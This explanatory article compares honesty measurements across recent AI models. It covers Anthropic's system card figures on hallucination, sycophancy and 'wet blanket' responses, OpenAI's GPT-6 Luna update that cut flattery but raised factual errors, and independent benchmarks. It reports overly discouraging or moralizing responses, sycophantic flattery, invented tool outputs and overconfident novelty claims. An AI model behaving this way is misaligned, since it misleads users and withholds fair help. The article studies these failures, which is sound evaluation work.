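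A new model can improve on some behaviors and get worse on others. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was markedly less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Training a model not to flatter people could make it too negative, although Anthropic's result does not establish that this caused the increase.

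More detailed figures exist for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The table compares its results with the best previous Claude result on each test, using hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

| Test | Best earlier Claude | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard: correct answers | about 41% | 60.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified: correct answers | about 46% | 70.2% |
| False premises: honest responses | 76.0% | 80.0% |
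| MASK: honesty under pressure | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Missing tools: no hallucination | 61.8% | 84.8% |
| Missing context: no hallucination | 80.8% | 93.8% |

The two tests of missing information are the most direct evidence on abstention. Earlier models often invented the output of a tool they didn't have, while Mythos Preview reported that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative. It improved less at rejecting false premises, which it still failed to do in a fifth of cases. The gains in correct answers could come from greater knowledge as well as better honesty training, and they don't show how often the model declined to answer.

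Both companies have since released newer models. Mowshowitz reviewed an OpenAI system card in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), and Anthropic's latest in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In an exercise with teams of specialists, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was highly capable of reviewing scientific literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", tending to overestimate how new minor variations on existing work were. Short factual questions would not reveal this kind of overconfidence.

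### Less flattery and more factual errors

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, OpenAI's report shows that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.

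| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length on health questions, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The standard error of the new MentalHealthBench score is about 0.97 points. If the old score had the same standard error and the two scores are independent, the three-point drop is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

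Shorter answers should contain fewer errors, other things being equal. If each answer contains 20 claims and each claim has a 2% chance of being false, about 33% of answers contain at least one error. With 12% fewer claims, that falls to about 30%. The higher error rates therefore suggest that individual claims became less reliable, unless OpenAI's six measures used questions whose answers did not get shorter.

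OpenAI changed length and tone together, so its results can't show whether reducing flattery made the model less accurate. It also published no comparison of how much flattery had fallen. The update is still a useful counterpart to the GPT-4o episode, because a model can become less sycophantic in style and less accurate at the same time. Developers would need to measure both before each release.

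The Luna report also shows the strengths and limits of self-reporting. OpenAI disclosed an unfavorable result for its own update, as it had when it published o3's higher hallucination rates. In September it had corrected Astra's health scores after finding a mistake in how it ran the tests. But outsiders cannot repeat a test that uses private conversations, and a developer can choose which tests to run and how precisely to report the results. For example, OpenAI showed Luna's factual errors only in a chart, so Infobae could give no figures for them.

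### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests avoid some of these problems, although they cannot show what caused a result either. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, scored from −100 to +100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 with 54 points, according to *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

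Such an index combines how often a model answers correctly with how often it hallucinates. If a right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining counts as zero, a model that answered 54% of questions correctly and declined the rest would score 54. A model that answered every question and got 77% right and 23% wrong would also score 54. The index alone therefore does not establish the claim in the Tom's Hardware headline that Gemini 4 Carbon is the model least likely to hallucinate.

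A Stanford University study tracked known weaknesses of language models over several years. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever cited nonexistent publications, but three weaknesses had grown worse, including sycophancy.

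This finding does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's report that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. One developer can improve on its previous model while models in general become more sycophantic, and researchers measure sycophancy in several ways. The contrast with invented references may also be partly because anyone can look up whether a publication exists, while a user who enjoys being agreed with has less reason to complain.
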